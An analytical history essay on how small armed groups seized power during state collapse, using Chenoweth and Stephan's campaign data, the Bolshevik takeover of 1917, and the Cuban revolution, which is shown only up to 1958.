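# Small armed vanguards that seized power during state collapse

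## What does the claim that armed minorities rarely win rest on?

A vanguard is a small, disciplined organisation that tries to seize state power by force of arms on behalf of a larger group it claims to lead. The best-known example is the Bolshevik party, which claimed to act for Russia's workers and overthrew the country's Provisional Government in October 1917. Fidel Castro's guerrillas took over Cuba in January 1959 after the dictator Fulgencio Batista fled, and the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement in Cambodia, captured the capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975. Each group started out far weaker than the state it took over.

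Most groups that take up arms against a government lose. The usual estimate, that about one in four wins, comes from a single research project designed to compare armed with unarmed resistance, so it is only indirect evidence of how often a small group captures a state.

### The figures

Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) traces the project to a disagreement at a workshop in 2006. Erica Chenoweth, then finishing a doctorate on terrorism, doubted the workshop's message that civil resistance could work better than armed revolt. Maria Stephan, another political scientist there, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the question. Together they built the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) dataset. Its unit is the campaign, defined as a sustained and organised effort to remove a government or win territorial independence.

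*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) reported the first results, from 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns had a success rate of 53%, and violent ones 26%. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019, 303 of them armed. Among the 565 that had ended by then, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the armed ones had succeeded outright. Another 12% of the armed campaigns had partly succeeded, and 61% had failed.

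Chenoweth does not split the 63 unfinished campaigns into armed and unarmed, so the number of armed campaigns that had ended could be anywhere from 240 to 303. A 26% success rate therefore means between 62 and 79 armed victories in 120 years. "Rarely" is a little strong for that, at least over the whole period.

The claim fits the recent record better. According to Chenoweth, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of armed ones succeeded from 2010 to 2019, and the armed success rate has been falling since the 1970s. One plausible reason for the decline is the loss of foreign money and weapons. Chenoweth notes that outside states armed and financed dozens of rebel groups during the Cold War, and that this support dropped sharply after the Soviet Union broke up. Chenoweth uses this to explain why fewer people now choose armed struggle, but it could also explain why those who do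 lose more often. The figures predate the Taliban's capture of Kabul in 2021 and the armed overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in Syria in 2024.

Newer releases of the data do not replace these rates. The NAVCO project page at Harvard's Ash Center describes a version with 627 mobilisations from 1900 to 2021 but gives no success rates for it. That is one campaign fewer than Chenoweth's 2020 total, although it covers two more years, so the researchers have evidently revised the list as well as extended it. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) introduced a more detailed version, with a record for each year of 389 campaigns between 1945 and 2013, and corrected known coding errors. Its main finding on success concerns nonviolent campaigns, whose success rate has declined since 2001. In 2025 Harvard Magazine reported that armed resistance was still becoming less effective, but gave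 no new figure.

### How the researchers code success

To code a campaign, the researchers first identify its peak. In the 2008 article, the peak is the year the most members took part or, if membership figures are missing, the year the campaign ended. They then compare the campaign's stated goal with what happened.

Stephan and Chenoweth's original article set the time limit for success at two years from the end of the campaign. Their 2011 book of the same title, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, requires a campaign to achieve its full goal within one year of its peak (chapter 1, "The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns"), as does Chenoweth's 2020 article. The armed success rate was 26% under both rules, which suggests that the choice of window matters little for armed groups. This makes sense because a rebel army that is about to win tends to attract recruits, so its peak year and its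 year of victory will often coincide.

Both versions also require the campaign to have had a discernible effect on the outcome. The 2011 chapter, for example, does not count the Greek resistance to Nazi occupation as a full success, because the Germans left Greece as a result of the Allies winning the war. This rule is sensible for judging methods of resistance but awkward for studying vanguards. A group that takes power after a foreign war has broken its government could also be denied a full success, depending on how a coder weighs the group's own contribution.

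Unfinished wars also explain some of the differences. The 2008 article codes a campaign still running in 2006 as a failure, and gives the West Papuan struggle against Indonesia, under way since 1964, as an example. The 2020 percentages cover only campaigns that had ended. Harvard Magazine adds that a campaign counted as a success only if it won without material aid from abroad, but this is hard to reconcile with the published work, which treats foreign aid as helping campaigns succeed.

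In all these versions, a group succeeds if it reaches its goal, so one that overthrows a government and loses power two years later still counts as a winner.

### What the rates leave out

The figures describe campaigns of almost any size, and nearly all of them, including the successful ones, involved only a minority of the population, whether armed or unarmed. According to Chenoweth's 2020 article, the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2% of the population in the 1980s, 2.7% in the 1990s and 1.3% since 2010. Chenoweth also found that governments have almost always yielded to movements that brought at least 3.5% of the population into the streets at their peak (Bahrain and Brunei are exceptions). The data therefore compare armed minorities with unarmed ones, which are usually larger.

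Very small groups mostly never enter the data. Harvard Magazine gives the threshold for inclusion as 1,000 participants. Stephan and Chenoweth took their armed cases mainly from lists of civil wars and counterinsurgency operations, and the most important list, the Correlates of War database, requires 1,000 battle deaths over the conflict. Thirty people who die attacking a barracks would not be listed, but if they survived, recruited for two years and fought a real war, they would appear as a campaign, with no indication of how few they were at the start.

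The 2008 study describes the absence of campaigns that governments crushed early as its major limitation, especially for nonviolent movements. The 2011 chapter replies that the bias applies to both sides, since many armed campaigns that were defeated early are missing too. This is a fair defence of the comparison between methods, but it makes 26% less reliable as a base rate (the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded) for a small group that is just starting out. If, for every armed campaign in the data, one other attempt failed too early to be listed, the success rate would fall from 26% to 13%. With nine such attempts for each listed campaign, it would be 2.6%. Nobody knows the true ratio, so the 26% is best read as the chance of winning for groups that have already grown large enough to fight a war.

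The armed campaigns also include wars of secession, however, which lower their overall success rate. In these wars, rebels want to leave the state, not seize its capital. In the 2011 chapter's data, only four of forty-one succeeded. That version covers 323 campaigns, of which a little over a hundred were nonviolent and roughly 220 were armed. Excluding the secessions raises the armed success rate to about 30%. The remaining armed campaigns still include both rebels who wanted to overthrow their own government and others who were fighting a foreign occupier.

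The chapter also excludes military coups, because its subject is groups outside the state. The 26% therefore omits officers who seized power with their own troops, however few they were. This exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves out some of the quickest seizures of power by small groups.

Researchers also disagree about the book's main comparison, between nonviolent and armed campaigns. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) repeated the book's analysis in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and concluded that comparisons across countries do not support a large advantage for nonviolent campaigns. In another version of the paper, *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?* (Holbein and Crabtree 2026), they object that the results change under modest and reasonable changes to the statistical model, that variables missing from the model could account for the results, and that some estimates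 depend on implausible assumptions. They add that none of this shows that nonviolence fails. Anyone who needs the book's regression results can start with the erratum and corrected tables that Chenoweth and Stephan have posted, both updated in April 2026. The dispute is mostly about the difference in success rates between the two methods and its causes. The finding that about a quarter of listed armed campaigns won is a simple count, so it depends much less on the choice of model.

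### What Chenoweth and Stephan make of the armed winners

They attribute the low success rate of armed campaigns to low participation. Joining a guerrilla band is dangerous, physically hard and morally off-putting to many people, so armed campaigns stay small. Armed campaigns also give the government's soldiers good reason to keep fighting, because rebels may kill a soldier who surrenders, and his own side may punish him if he deserts.

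The 2011 chapter nonetheless reports that more than one in four violent campaigns has succeeded. It suggests that armed insurgencies tend to win when they have the support of a foreign state or mass popular support, which is also what makes nonviolent campaigns succeed. On this account, foreign sponsorship helps most when the government is weak or preys on its own population, because the rebels then look like a credible threat and people become more willing to join them. The chapter adds that sponsors are fickle and that foreign money can make fighters less disciplined.

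Estimates in the 2008 article also support this. Among campaigns that met with violent repression, defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success, and support from a foreign state more than tripled them. Defection means that soldiers or officials stop serving the government, and the article counts only large, systematic failures to carry out orders. These estimates pool armed and unarmed campaigns, so they cannot be applied directly to guerrillas.

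This defection measure is the closest the 2008 data come to the condition of the state. But it records any breakdown up to the end of the campaign, so it does not distinguish an army that the rebels wore down from one that was already dissolving when they arrived, a difference that matters a great deal for vanguards. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge more generally that because they recorded each campaign once, at its peak, they could make only tentative claims about what caused what. The remaining variables in their model (how democratic the government was, how long the conflict lasted, whether it took place during the Cold War) do not make this distinction either. The most useful number would be the success rate of armed groups facing a state that had already stopped functioning. These publications do not contain it, so the remaining evidence is the historical cases.

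### Terms, and the test for a counterexample

Comparing the cases requires distinguishing a vanguard's core from its coalition. The core is the vanguard's own members and fighters. The coalition is everyone whose help, or refusal to resist, the vanguard relied on, such as allied parties, peasants who fed the fighters, and regiments that stayed in barracks. A small core can have a very large coalition, so "a few hundred men took over the country" and "armed groups win when they have mass support" can both be true of the same event.

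State collapse means that a government can no longer get its orders carried out, above all by its armed forces. The ministries may still be open and the head of government still issuing decrees. A window of state weakness is a limited period in which a government cannot defend itself against a challenger it would normally defeat. Some windows close when a war ends or loyal troops return to the capital.

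One armed victory does not refute the claim that armed minorities rarely win, since a success rate of 26% already allows for dozens of them. The claim worth testing is that a small armed group has poor odds whatever the state of the government it attacks. A case counts as a counterexample to that claim if it meets three conditions together:

- The core was small when the attempt began, measured against the country's population and the government's army. Later growth does not disqualify it. A party of some thousands in an empire of more than a hundred million people passes.
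- The group seized the central government by arms or the open threat of them. Secession does not count, and neither does an election victory or a coup by the government's own officers.
- The state was already failing before the final push.

The last condition is the easiest to abuse, because any government looks weak once it has fallen. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth criticizes explanations of why movements win or lose on these grounds, noting that observers thought Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan was immovable until protesters brought it down in 2019, and that governments like his get called weak only afterwards. The evidence of failure therefore has to date from before the seizure and be something other than the seizure itself, such as mass desertion, units refusing orders, unpaid troops, or a foreign state cutting off its supply of money, arms or troops.

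## How did the Bolsheviks take power in October 1917?

In February 1917, strikes and mutinies in Petrograd (now St Petersburg), then Russia's capital, brought down Tsar Nicholas II. A Provisional Government of liberals took over the ministries, and moderate socialists joined it in May. It promised elections to a Constituent Assembly, which would settle how Russia was to be governed. Alongside it stood the Petrograd Soviet, a council elected by the city's workers and soldiers. Eight months later the Bolsheviks, a Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, arrested the government's ministers in the Winter Palace. Fewer than fifty people died. (Dates in this section follow the calendar Russia then used, which ran thirteen days behind the Western one. The Bolsheviks took power on 25 October, or 7 November elsewhere.)

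Few people died in the seizure because the soldiers stationed in the capital had already stopped obeying the government. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch traced how this happened in *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*.

### The garrison and Order Number One

The Petrograd garrison had already determined whether a government survived. It stayed loyal during the 1905 revolution, which the monarchy survived, but in February 1917 its units joined the crowds one after another and the monarchy fell.

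By 1917 the Petrograd garrison was a much weaker force. The guards regiments at its core had lost most of their specially trained peasant soldiers in the campaigns of 1914–16. The replacements were poorly trained wartime recruits, also mostly peasants, and many had already served at the front and did not want to return. The regiments were really reserve battalions that mainly trained replacements for frontline units, so soldiers in Petrograd could expect to be sent to fight.

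Rabinowitch estimates that 215,000 to 300,000 soldiers were in and around Petrograd in February, and perhaps 150,000 by autumn, after summer transfers to the front. Published figures vary widely, partly because historians disagree about which units to count. Many of the troops were short of weapons, but arms factories and depots were close by. The old police force had disintegrated, so the government depended on these same soldiers to keep order.

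The Provisional Government lost command of the Petrograd garrison almost at once. Under pressure from the Soviet, it promised in its first proclamation not to disarm the units that had joined the revolution or remove them from the city. At about the same time, the Soviet issued Order Number One, which required every unit to elect a committee and put all weapons under the committees' control. Soldiers were to obey the new authorities' military orders only where these did not conflict with the Soviet's.

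The effect was visible by April, when several regiments joined demonstrations against the government's foreign policy. General Lavr Kornilov, who commanded the Petrograd military district, ordered them back to barracks. They ignored him and stopped only when the Soviet's Executive Committee told them to. The state had therefore begun to collapse in the capital before the Bolsheviks had much support among the troops.

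The government could tolerate this for the moment because the Soviet's leaders came from two moderate socialist parties, the Mensheviks and the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), which both supported the government on the main questions.

### The Military Organization and the July uprising

All the main parties set up military branches, but Rabinowitch finds that only the Bolsheviks' branch, the Military Organization, was really active in the garrison. Its leaders almost took for granted that control of the garrison meant control of Petrograd, which would leave a party well placed to win Russia. They also expected soldiers leaving for the front to spread the party's ideas there.

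The Military Organization set up party cells in battalions and companies, opened a soldiers' club and published a newspaper, *Soldatskaia pravda*. Its circulation quickly reached 50,000, half of it in the garrison and half at the front. The paper called for immediate peace, the confiscation of farmland and the transfer of power to the soviets. It also attacked each attempt to restore discipline or send men to the front, often in articles by soldiers. Progress was slow at first because the party had few trained agitators, and Lenin's return from exile through enemy Germany in April made it harder to preach against the war. By mid-May the Military Organization had well over a thousand members in Petrograd.

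The party as a whole was far larger. It claimed about 240,000 members at its congress that summer, less than 0.25 per cent of the empire's population of more than a hundred million. The total is rough because local branches kept poor records. In *The History of the Russian Revolution*, Leon Trotsky quotes a delegate from one town where the party had undivided influence but no regular register of members. Trotsky helped direct the seizure of power, so his history is also a defence of it.

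In June the army launched an offensive, and the garrison received orders to send men and weapons. On 3 July the First Machine Gun Regiment, one of the most Bolshevik units in the city, responded by starting an uprising to overthrow the government and force the Soviet to take power. Members of the Military Organization helped organise it, and large numbers of factory workers joined in. Lenin thought it premature, and the party's Central Committee agreed to lead it only late and reluctantly.

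At the height of the July uprising, almost no troops in Petrograd would defend the government. But several of the regiments that had rebelled first in February stayed in their barracks, and others lost interest within hours. Then news came that loyal troops were on their way from the front, and the authorities released evidence purporting to show that Lenin was a German agent. Regiments that had stayed neutral now came to the government's aid, and the uprising collapsed. Control of the city's streets was not enough to take power while troops outside the city would still march for the government.

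The repression that followed was severe on paper. Alexander Kerensky, the new head of government, approved a plan to disband the most rebellious regiments, purge others and remove 100,000 men from the garrison. The authorities banned *Soldatskaia pravda* and arrested many of the Military Organization's junior leaders, and Lenin went into hiding.

Much of the plan failed. Commanders at the front did not want mutinous soldiers as replacements. An official commission gathered persuasive evidence of the Bolsheviks' part in the uprising, but the government did not publish it and never tried any of the arrested Bolsheviks. The top leaders of the Military Organization escaped arrest and rebuilt it, and their newspaper soon reappeared under another name. Meanwhile, the June offensive had failed and the Germans had broken through. The government and the Soviet's leaders still put the war first, so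 the Bolsheviks were the only major party that had not compromised itself by supporting it.

### The Kornilov affair

In late August Kornilov, by then commander-in-chief of the army, tried to set up a military dictatorship. To stop him, the government and the Soviet released imprisoned Bolsheviks and authorised weapons for the party's supporters in the garrison and factories. Bolsheviks in the soviets helped organise the resistance, and the attempt failed.

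The Kornilov affair destroyed the officers' remaining authority, and they could hardly carry out routine duties. It also ruined Kerensky's standing. Vladimir Woytinsky, the government's commissar on the Northern Front, recalled that every soldier knew Kerensky and Kornilov had negotiated beforehand about bringing back the death penalty, curbing the soldiers' committees and returning power to the officers. To the average soldier, it looked like the High Command and the head of the government had plotted against him together.

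Many regiments now purged their officers for a second time. According to the revolutionary writer Victor Serge, Bolshevik resolutions won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet for the first time on 31 August and in the Moscow Soviet on 6 September. Trotsky became president of the Petrograd Soviet on 25 September. Even soldiers from the units that had put down the July uprising voted for Bolshevik resolutions demanding soviet power.

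This support was broad but shallow. Rabinowitch thinks only a fairly small share of the soldiers were politically active in September, and he describes the garrison as closer to an unstable mob than a disciplined guard. Most of all, the men wanted to avoid the front.

### Lenin's letters and the party's doubts

On 12 and 14 September Lenin, hiding in Finland, wrote to the party's leaders demanding that they overthrow the government immediately. He told them to set up a headquarters, take the Peter and Paul Fortress and Petrograd's telephone and telegraph exchanges, and arrest the ministers and the army's general staff. He argued that the party now had majority support and that its enemies were wavering. He also claimed that Kerensky was about to surrender the city to the Germans, and that this would make the party's chances far worse.

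The Central Committee kept one copy of each letter and took steps to keep its followers off the streets. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, later said that the committee had voted to burn the letters.

This probably saved the party. In *Reflections on the Bolsheviks, the October Revolution, and early Soviet state building*, Rabinowitch (2010) says he has always concluded that an attempt in mid-September would have ended in a worse defeat than July. Trotsky was more optimistic. He thought that the party could have taken Petrograd in July but not kept it, and that from mid-September until about December it could hope to do both. Yet he conceded that the outcome of a fight in September seemed doubtful. The garrison still contained five or six thousand hostile military cadets and three Cossack regiments, and most of the other soldiers had no thought of fighting under the Bolshevik banner.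 On either account, the state was not weak enough before September for the party to take power and keep it.

Lenin secretly returned to Petrograd, and on 10 October the Central Committee voted ten to two to put an armed uprising on the agenda, but set no date. The two opponents, Lev Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev, circulated a memorandum against the decision, and on 18 October Kamenev all but revealed the plan in a newspaper.

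Reports from the districts were discouraging. Of the nineteen local representatives who spoke at a party meeting on 15 October, eight thought people in their area were in a fighting mood, six described the mood as unclear, and five said people did not want to take to the streets. V. I. Nevskii, a leader of the Military Organization, reported that the workers had no fighting spirit and the soldiers even less. He also said the party had made no preparations in the provinces, and that peasants in several of them had threatened to withhold bread if there was an uprising. Another speaker had seen widespread drunkenness, even among Bolsheviks. The next day M. V. Volodarskii, the party's top agitator in the city, said his daily appeals met with "bewilderment".

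### Why it mattered to act in the Soviet's name

The same reports suggested that an uprising would win more support if the Soviet called it than if the party did. Nevskii also said that the whole garrison would support an uprising if the Soviet organised it. A district organiser reported that the masses in his area would come out against the government at the Soviet's request, but that few would do so for the party.

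Trotsky later divided the people the party counted on into three groups. Some, mainly industrial workers, would follow the Bolsheviks unconditionally. A larger group, including most of the soldiers, would follow them only if they acted through the soviets. The rest supported the soviets despite the Bolsheviks who led them. He gives the example of the Moscow garrison, which had voted 90% Bolshevik in September. Delegates there thought all of it might come out for the Soviet, but did not know whether it would come out for the party. He also describes a squad of truck drivers that would not pass a resolution for insurrection, so the Bolsheviks proposed that it carry out whatever the coming national Congress of Soviets demanded.

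The Congress was due to open on 20 October but was postponed to the 25th. Trotsky and many of the party's Petrograd leaders therefore wanted the Soviet to carry out the seizure, present each step as self-defence and have the Congress approve the result. Rabinowitch also argues in his 2010 lecture that if the party had struck in its own name, it could have lost allies such as the Left SRs, the radical wing of the SRs, and made troops on the nearby Northern Front more likely to intervene.

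### How the Military Revolutionary Committee took over the garrison

Kerensky gave the Bolsheviks their pretext on 5 October, when he instructed Polkovnikov, the commander of the Petrograd military district, to prepare the garrison for transfer to the front. The official reason was the German advance, but Russian commanders did not seriously fear an early attack on Petrograd. Rabinowitch concludes that the government saw a chance to get rid of its most unruly troops.

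The soldiers suspected a second Kornilov plot, and the Bolsheviks encouraged that suspicion. Almost all the major regiments that had refused to follow the Bolsheviks in July now rejected the government and pledged support to the Soviet. The units the government trusted most, such as the Cossacks and the regiments it had brought in after July, either declared themselves neutral or sided with the Soviet.

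The committee that led the seizure grew out of a proposal by the Bolsheviks' opponents. The Mensheviks wanted the soldiers to prepare for transfer and suggested that the Soviet form a committee to examine the city's defence. To their surprise, the Bolsheviks agreed. According to Trotsky, the Military Organization had already drawn up plans for a body to lead an uprising, but had not worked out how to fit it into an elected Soviet that met openly and included hostile parties. The soldiers' section of the Soviet approved the new committee's rules by 283 votes to 1, with 23 abstentions.

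The Military Revolutionary Committee formed on 16 October with about 66 members, including Bolsheviks, Left SRs and anarchists. The Bolsheviks chose a young Left SR, P. E. Lazimir, as chairman to make the committee look non-partisan, but in practice Trotsky and the leaders of the Military Organization controlled it.

The committee began work on 20 October. In the main units and arms depots it replaced the government's commissars with its own, many of them young officers who had been in prison since July. On 21 October it demanded the right to approve every order to the troops. Polkovnikov refused, so the committee got almost the whole garrison to agree that an order without the committee's signature was invalid.

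The soldiers had in effect been checking orders with the Soviet since April. The Soviet's earlier leaders had rarely objected to the government's orders, but its new ones openly wanted to overthrow the government. By 23 October, the committee had taken command of the garrison and the distribution of arms without firing a shot. Trotsky thought that this left the outcome "three-fourths, if not nine-tenths, settled", and Rabinowitch considers his judgment close to the truth.

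### The fall of the Winter Palace

Early on 24 October Kerensky tried to regain control. Military cadets closed two Bolshevik newspapers, and the government ordered the arrest of the committee's members. The committee sent soldiers to reopen the presses. Over the next day its forces occupied the telegraph office, the railway stations, the post office, the power station and the telephone exchange. The committee described all its actions as defensive until Lenin intervened in person before dawn on 25 October. It then began an open attack on the government.

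Most of the guards the Bolshevik forces met did not resist. Jacobin's *The Day That Shook the World* (2017) describes forty sailors arriving at the State Bank at six in the morning. The soldiers on duty had promised to protect the bank from robbers but otherwise stay neutral, so they stood aside. Trotsky writes that when Kerensky told a visitor from the front that there was an armed insurrection, the man laughed because the streets were perfectly quiet.

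Trotsky puts the number who took part in the final operations at "hardly more than 25 or 30 thousand at the most", no more than a fifth of the garrison's strength. In the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia entry *October Revolution (October Armed Revolt) of 1917*, A. M. Kulegin counts more than 20,000 Red Guards (armed factory workers under the committee's direction), plus soldiers and sailors. About 11,000 people took part in capturing the Winter Palace. Kulegin counts about 10,000 people on the government's side in the whole city, most of them cadets, with about 2,700 in the palace.

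The historian Yulia Kantor, quoted in Russia Beyond's *The fall of the Winter Palace*, gives a much lower figure of 500 to 700 defenders in and around the palace, and says they kept leaving and coming back. The two estimates may differ partly because they refer to different times of day.

Kerensky had already left to look for loyal troops. The committee's forces had surrounded the palace by six in the evening and issued an ultimatum at seven. At 9:40 the cruiser *Aurora* fired a blank shot, and about an hour later the first groups began to get inside. They arrested the ministers shortly after two in the morning on 26 October. The trams kept running, and the theatres stayed open. Kulegin puts the death toll in the city over these days at 46, with about 50 wounded.

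The takeover went differently in Moscow, where the fighting was bitter. Workers' Liberty (2017), a socialist group, points out that the Bolsheviks there had a majority in the workers' soviet but not in the separate soldiers' soviet, and could not be sure of the garrison. Moscow's soldiers had voted heavily for the party in September, which suggests that votes helped the party much less when it did not control the body that the soldiers obeyed.

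The Petrograd garrison was not much use in battle. According to Rabinowitch, the Baltic sailors and the Red Guards were more reliable and effective when the Bolsheviks fought to keep power.

### The Constituent Assembly

Elections to the Constituent Assembly began on 12 November, less than three weeks after the seizure. The Provisional Government had repeatedly put off major decisions until the Assembly could meet, then postponed the elections. Lenin let them go ahead. Siegelbaum's *Constituent Assembly* gives the SRs roughly half of the approximately 42 million votes and the Bolsheviks about ten million, or 24%. Published results differ, and the Presidential Library's *Elections to the Constituent Assembly began* reports a range of 22.5% to 25% for the Bolsheviks.

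The party had therefore lost a national election, but its voters were concentrated where they could do most to protect the new government. Lenin (1919) analysed returns from 54 constituencies published by N. V. Svyatitsky, an SR. The percentages for the fronts below are calculated from the vote counts Lenin gives.

| Area | Bolsheviks | Russian SRs |
|---|---|---|
| Petrograd city | 45% | 16% |
| Moscow city | 50% | 8% |
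| Northern Front | 62% | 31% |
| Western Front | 67% | 19% |
| South-Western Front | 30% | 40% |
| Romanian Front | 15% | 60% |
| Volga and Black Earth provinces | 16% | 70% |
| Siberia | 10% | 75% |

Lenin wrote that the armed forces were "half Bolshevik" by then, but his own figures give the party 38% of the military vote, or 40% with his estimate for the Baltic Fleet. His point about location is stronger. The Northern and Western fronts were the closest to Petrograd and Moscow, so any large force sent to rescue the government would probably have had to come from them.

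These votes are imperfect evidence of opinion in October, because people cast them after the Bolsheviks had issued decrees on peace and land. In *Year One in Petrograd*, Smith says the decrees made the new government very popular in the capital.

In December Lenin argued that the result of the Constituent Assembly election did not bind the Bolsheviks, partly because the ballot had not separated the Left SRs, who supported the October seizure, from the SRs who opposed it. This argument had some merit, since the SRs had drawn up their lists before the party split, but it was a reason to hold another election. Lenin also claimed that the soviets were a higher form of democracy than the Assembly, and on that view no Assembly election could have settled the matter.

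About 700 delegates to the Constituent Assembly met on 5 January 1918 and elected Victor Chernov, a Socialist Revolutionary, as president. Soldiers and Red Guards surrounding the building told the delegates to adjourn, and the next day Red Guards kept them out. The Assembly never met in Petrograd again, and the Bolsheviks then fought a civil war that lasted until 1921.

### Coup or popular revolution?

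People began arguing almost at once over what to call these events. The purest case for calling them a coup is that technique was enough to take power. The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte, in *The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection, 1917*, credited Lenin with the strategy of the revolution and Trotsky with the tactics of the coup. According to Trotsky, who ridiculed him, Malaparte believed these tactics did not depend on conditions in Russia and would have worked just as well against a French government.

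The July Days are good evidence that a weakly defended capital was not enough for the Bolsheviks to take power. In July, their supporters could move freely through Petrograd with almost no local troops defending the government, yet they still lost once help was on its way from the front. In October the government called for help again, but by then the Kornilov affair had destroyed most of the army's willingness to provide it.

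The American historian Richard Pipes called the October Revolution "the capture of governmental power by a small minority", as quoted on Penguin Random House's page for *The Russian Revolution*. Publishers Weekly's review of *A Concise History of the Russian Revolution* summarises his later account as a tightly organised conspiracy with a show of mass participation but almost no mass involvement. Some of the evidence fits this view. The streets were quiet, relatively few people took part, and the party's own organisers had reported widespread apathy ten days earlier.

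Rabinowitch grew up among Russian émigrés who held much the same view, and abandoned it after studying the newspapers, minutes and memoirs of 1917. He argues that the Bolsheviks' programme was immensely popular among Petrograd's workers and soldiers, and that the party succeeded partly because it was open and divided enough to listen to them. A tightly disciplined party would have obeyed Lenin in September and probably lost. A contributor to The New York Review of Books praised the detail in his 1976 book on the seizure of power, but doubted that it revealed anything new about the main events.

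Trotsky argued that an uprising needs both conspiratorial planning and mass support. He claimed that the Bolsheviks could take power with a small force because an overwhelming majority in the barracks and the workers' districts already supported them. He was partly right, since the garrison had overwhelmingly rejected Kerensky, but Rabinowitch finds that the vast majority of its soldiers did not want a purely Bolshevik government. They opposed the war, supported the Soviet, and feared a repeat of the Kornilov affair. Smith likewise says that most workers and soldiers took "soviet power" to mean a government of all the socialist parties, without the liberals.

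The Congress of Soviets might have produced a coalition government of socialist parties. Rabinowitch believes that the arriving delegates were almost certain to try to form one, and that Lenin insisted on striking first to prevent it. After the attack on the government, even the Left SRs temporarily refused to join, and the Bolsheviks formed a cabinet alone. Smith is more doubtful that a coalition was possible, because the parties disagreed so deeply about what kind of revolution they were in.

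The Bolsheviks therefore took power in two steps. The overthrow of the Provisional Government had wide support in the capital, so Pipes's description does not fit it well. But only a minority created the all-Bolshevik government, and "coup" is a fair word for that step.

The garrison mattered chiefly because it refused to fight for Kerensky. Rabinowitch doubts that the Bolsheviks could have been sure of winning against even a few well-armed and disciplined units. Bolshevik propaganda had helped make such units scarce, but so had the war, Order Number One and Kornilov's attempted coup, none of which the Bolsheviks had initiated. During these events, they were the only party that made a serious effort to win over the soldiers.

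## How did Castro's guerrillas defeat Batista's army?

Cuba's army was still obeying orders when Fidel Castro's guerrillas landed in December 1956, whereas the soldiers in Petrograd had stopped obeying the government before the Bolsheviks moved against it. Most of Cuba's army kept obeying for almost two years, but it collapsed within a few weeks at the end of 1958. The guerrillas had several thousand fighters by then, but they had survived most of the war with a few hundred.

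Fulgencio Batista was a general who had dominated Cuban politics in the 1930s and served as elected president from 1940 to 1944. He took power again in a coup in March 1952, shortly before an election he was unlikely to win. Castro, then a young lawyer, was running for Congress in that election. On 26 July 1953 he led an attack on the Moncada barracks in Santiago de Cuba, the main city of the eastern province of Oriente. According to *Inside the Cuban Revolution* (Sweig 2002), he had about 160 rebels with him, and Batista's forces captured, tortured and murdered nearly half of them. Castro left prison under an amnesty in 1955 and went to Mexico to prepare an invasion. He named his organisation the 26th of July Movement after the date of the attack.

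### An army built around one man

Batista's own coup had shown how easily a few officers could take over Cuba. The United States Army Special Operations Command's *Case Studies in Insurgency and Revolutionary Warfare*, first published in 1963, attributes the coup to a group of 15 to 20 captains and lieutenants. They seized the Havana barracks, then used telephone and telegraph to bring in the provincial garrisons, all in little more than an hour.

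Batista had good reason to fear that other officers would copy his coup, and he promoted men for loyalty. Alberto del Río Chaviano, a retired captain at the time of the coup, became a colonel and took command of the army in Oriente. Some professional officers conspired against Batista. In April 1956 the government uncovered a plot led by Colonel Ramón Barquín and imprisoned him. In September 1957 sailors at the Cienfuegos naval base mutinied alongside members of Castro's movement, and Batista had to use aircraft and tanks to retake the city.

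Civilian politics depended on Batista just as heavily. The main interest groups, such as business and the trade unions, dealt with him in person or through lobbyists, and most soon accepted the coup. In 1955 and 1956 moderate opponents tried to negotiate early elections, but he refused. Sweig argues that his refusal strengthened the case for armed revolt. It also meant there was no independent party or parliament to hold the state together if he left.

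### How many guerrillas there were

The counts come mainly from Castro's own statements and from American officials, and they do not all measure the same thing. The U.S. Department of Defense (2023) puts the number who escaped into the Sierra Maestra, the mountains of southern Oriente, at about 20. The November 1958 figure comes from the CIA's *The Cuban Political Dilemma* (1958), a declassified secret memorandum. The other 1958 figures come from the United States Army Special Operations Command study.

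| Date | Fighters | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1956 | 82 | Everyone who landed from the yacht *Granma* |
| Mid-December 1956 | about 20 | Survivors who reached the Sierra Maestra |
| April 1958 | 180 | Men with Castro himself |
| Mid-1958 | under 1,000 | All guerrillas in the countryside |
| August 1958 | 220 | The two columns sent west |
| Early November 1958 | over 5,000 | Castro's armed forces |
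| December 1958 | about 7,300 | All uniformed guerrilla units |

In the spring of 1958, TIME's *Cuba* reported about a thousand rebels in five columns in Oriente alone, so growth that year was less steep than a comparison of 180 with 7,300 implies. The guerrillas still multiplied at least fivefold in the last six months of the war, and many who fought in December had joined when the rebels were already winning.

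Estimates of Batista's forces in 1958 range from about 20,000 to 50,000 men, perhaps because some include police and auxiliaries. Even by the lowest estimate, his soldiers outnumbered the guerrillas by more than twenty to one in mid-1958.

### Survival in the Sierra Maestra

The invasion began as a disaster. Frank País, who ran the movement's underground in Oriente, had organised an uprising in Santiago for 30 November 1956 to pin down the army and police while Castro landed, though he initially thought it unwise. The uprising produced only a few work stoppages and acts of sabotage, and Castro's boat, the *Granma*, arrived two days late. Within days, soldiers surprised the landing party and killed or captured most of it.

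The survivors needed the mountain peasants for food, shelter and warning of the army's movements. Most of the guerrillas were middle-class men from the towns, and the Special Operations Command study describes the peasants as "utterly alien" to most of them. Relations improved as the guerrillas realised how much they needed local help. They also saw how poor the area was, and their dealings with the peasants led to a land reform programme in the mountains.

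The army gave the peasants further reason to help the guerrillas. In 1958 The New York Times carried travellers' reports that one district commander had ordered his men to coat every local person's hands with paraffin wax and shoot anyone with traces of nitrate, a sign of having fired a gun. Soldiers also kept workers out of the mountain coffee plantations. About 200 shops had disappeared along one 100-mile stretch. The army had burned some and frightened owners had closed others, but rebels had also looted some.

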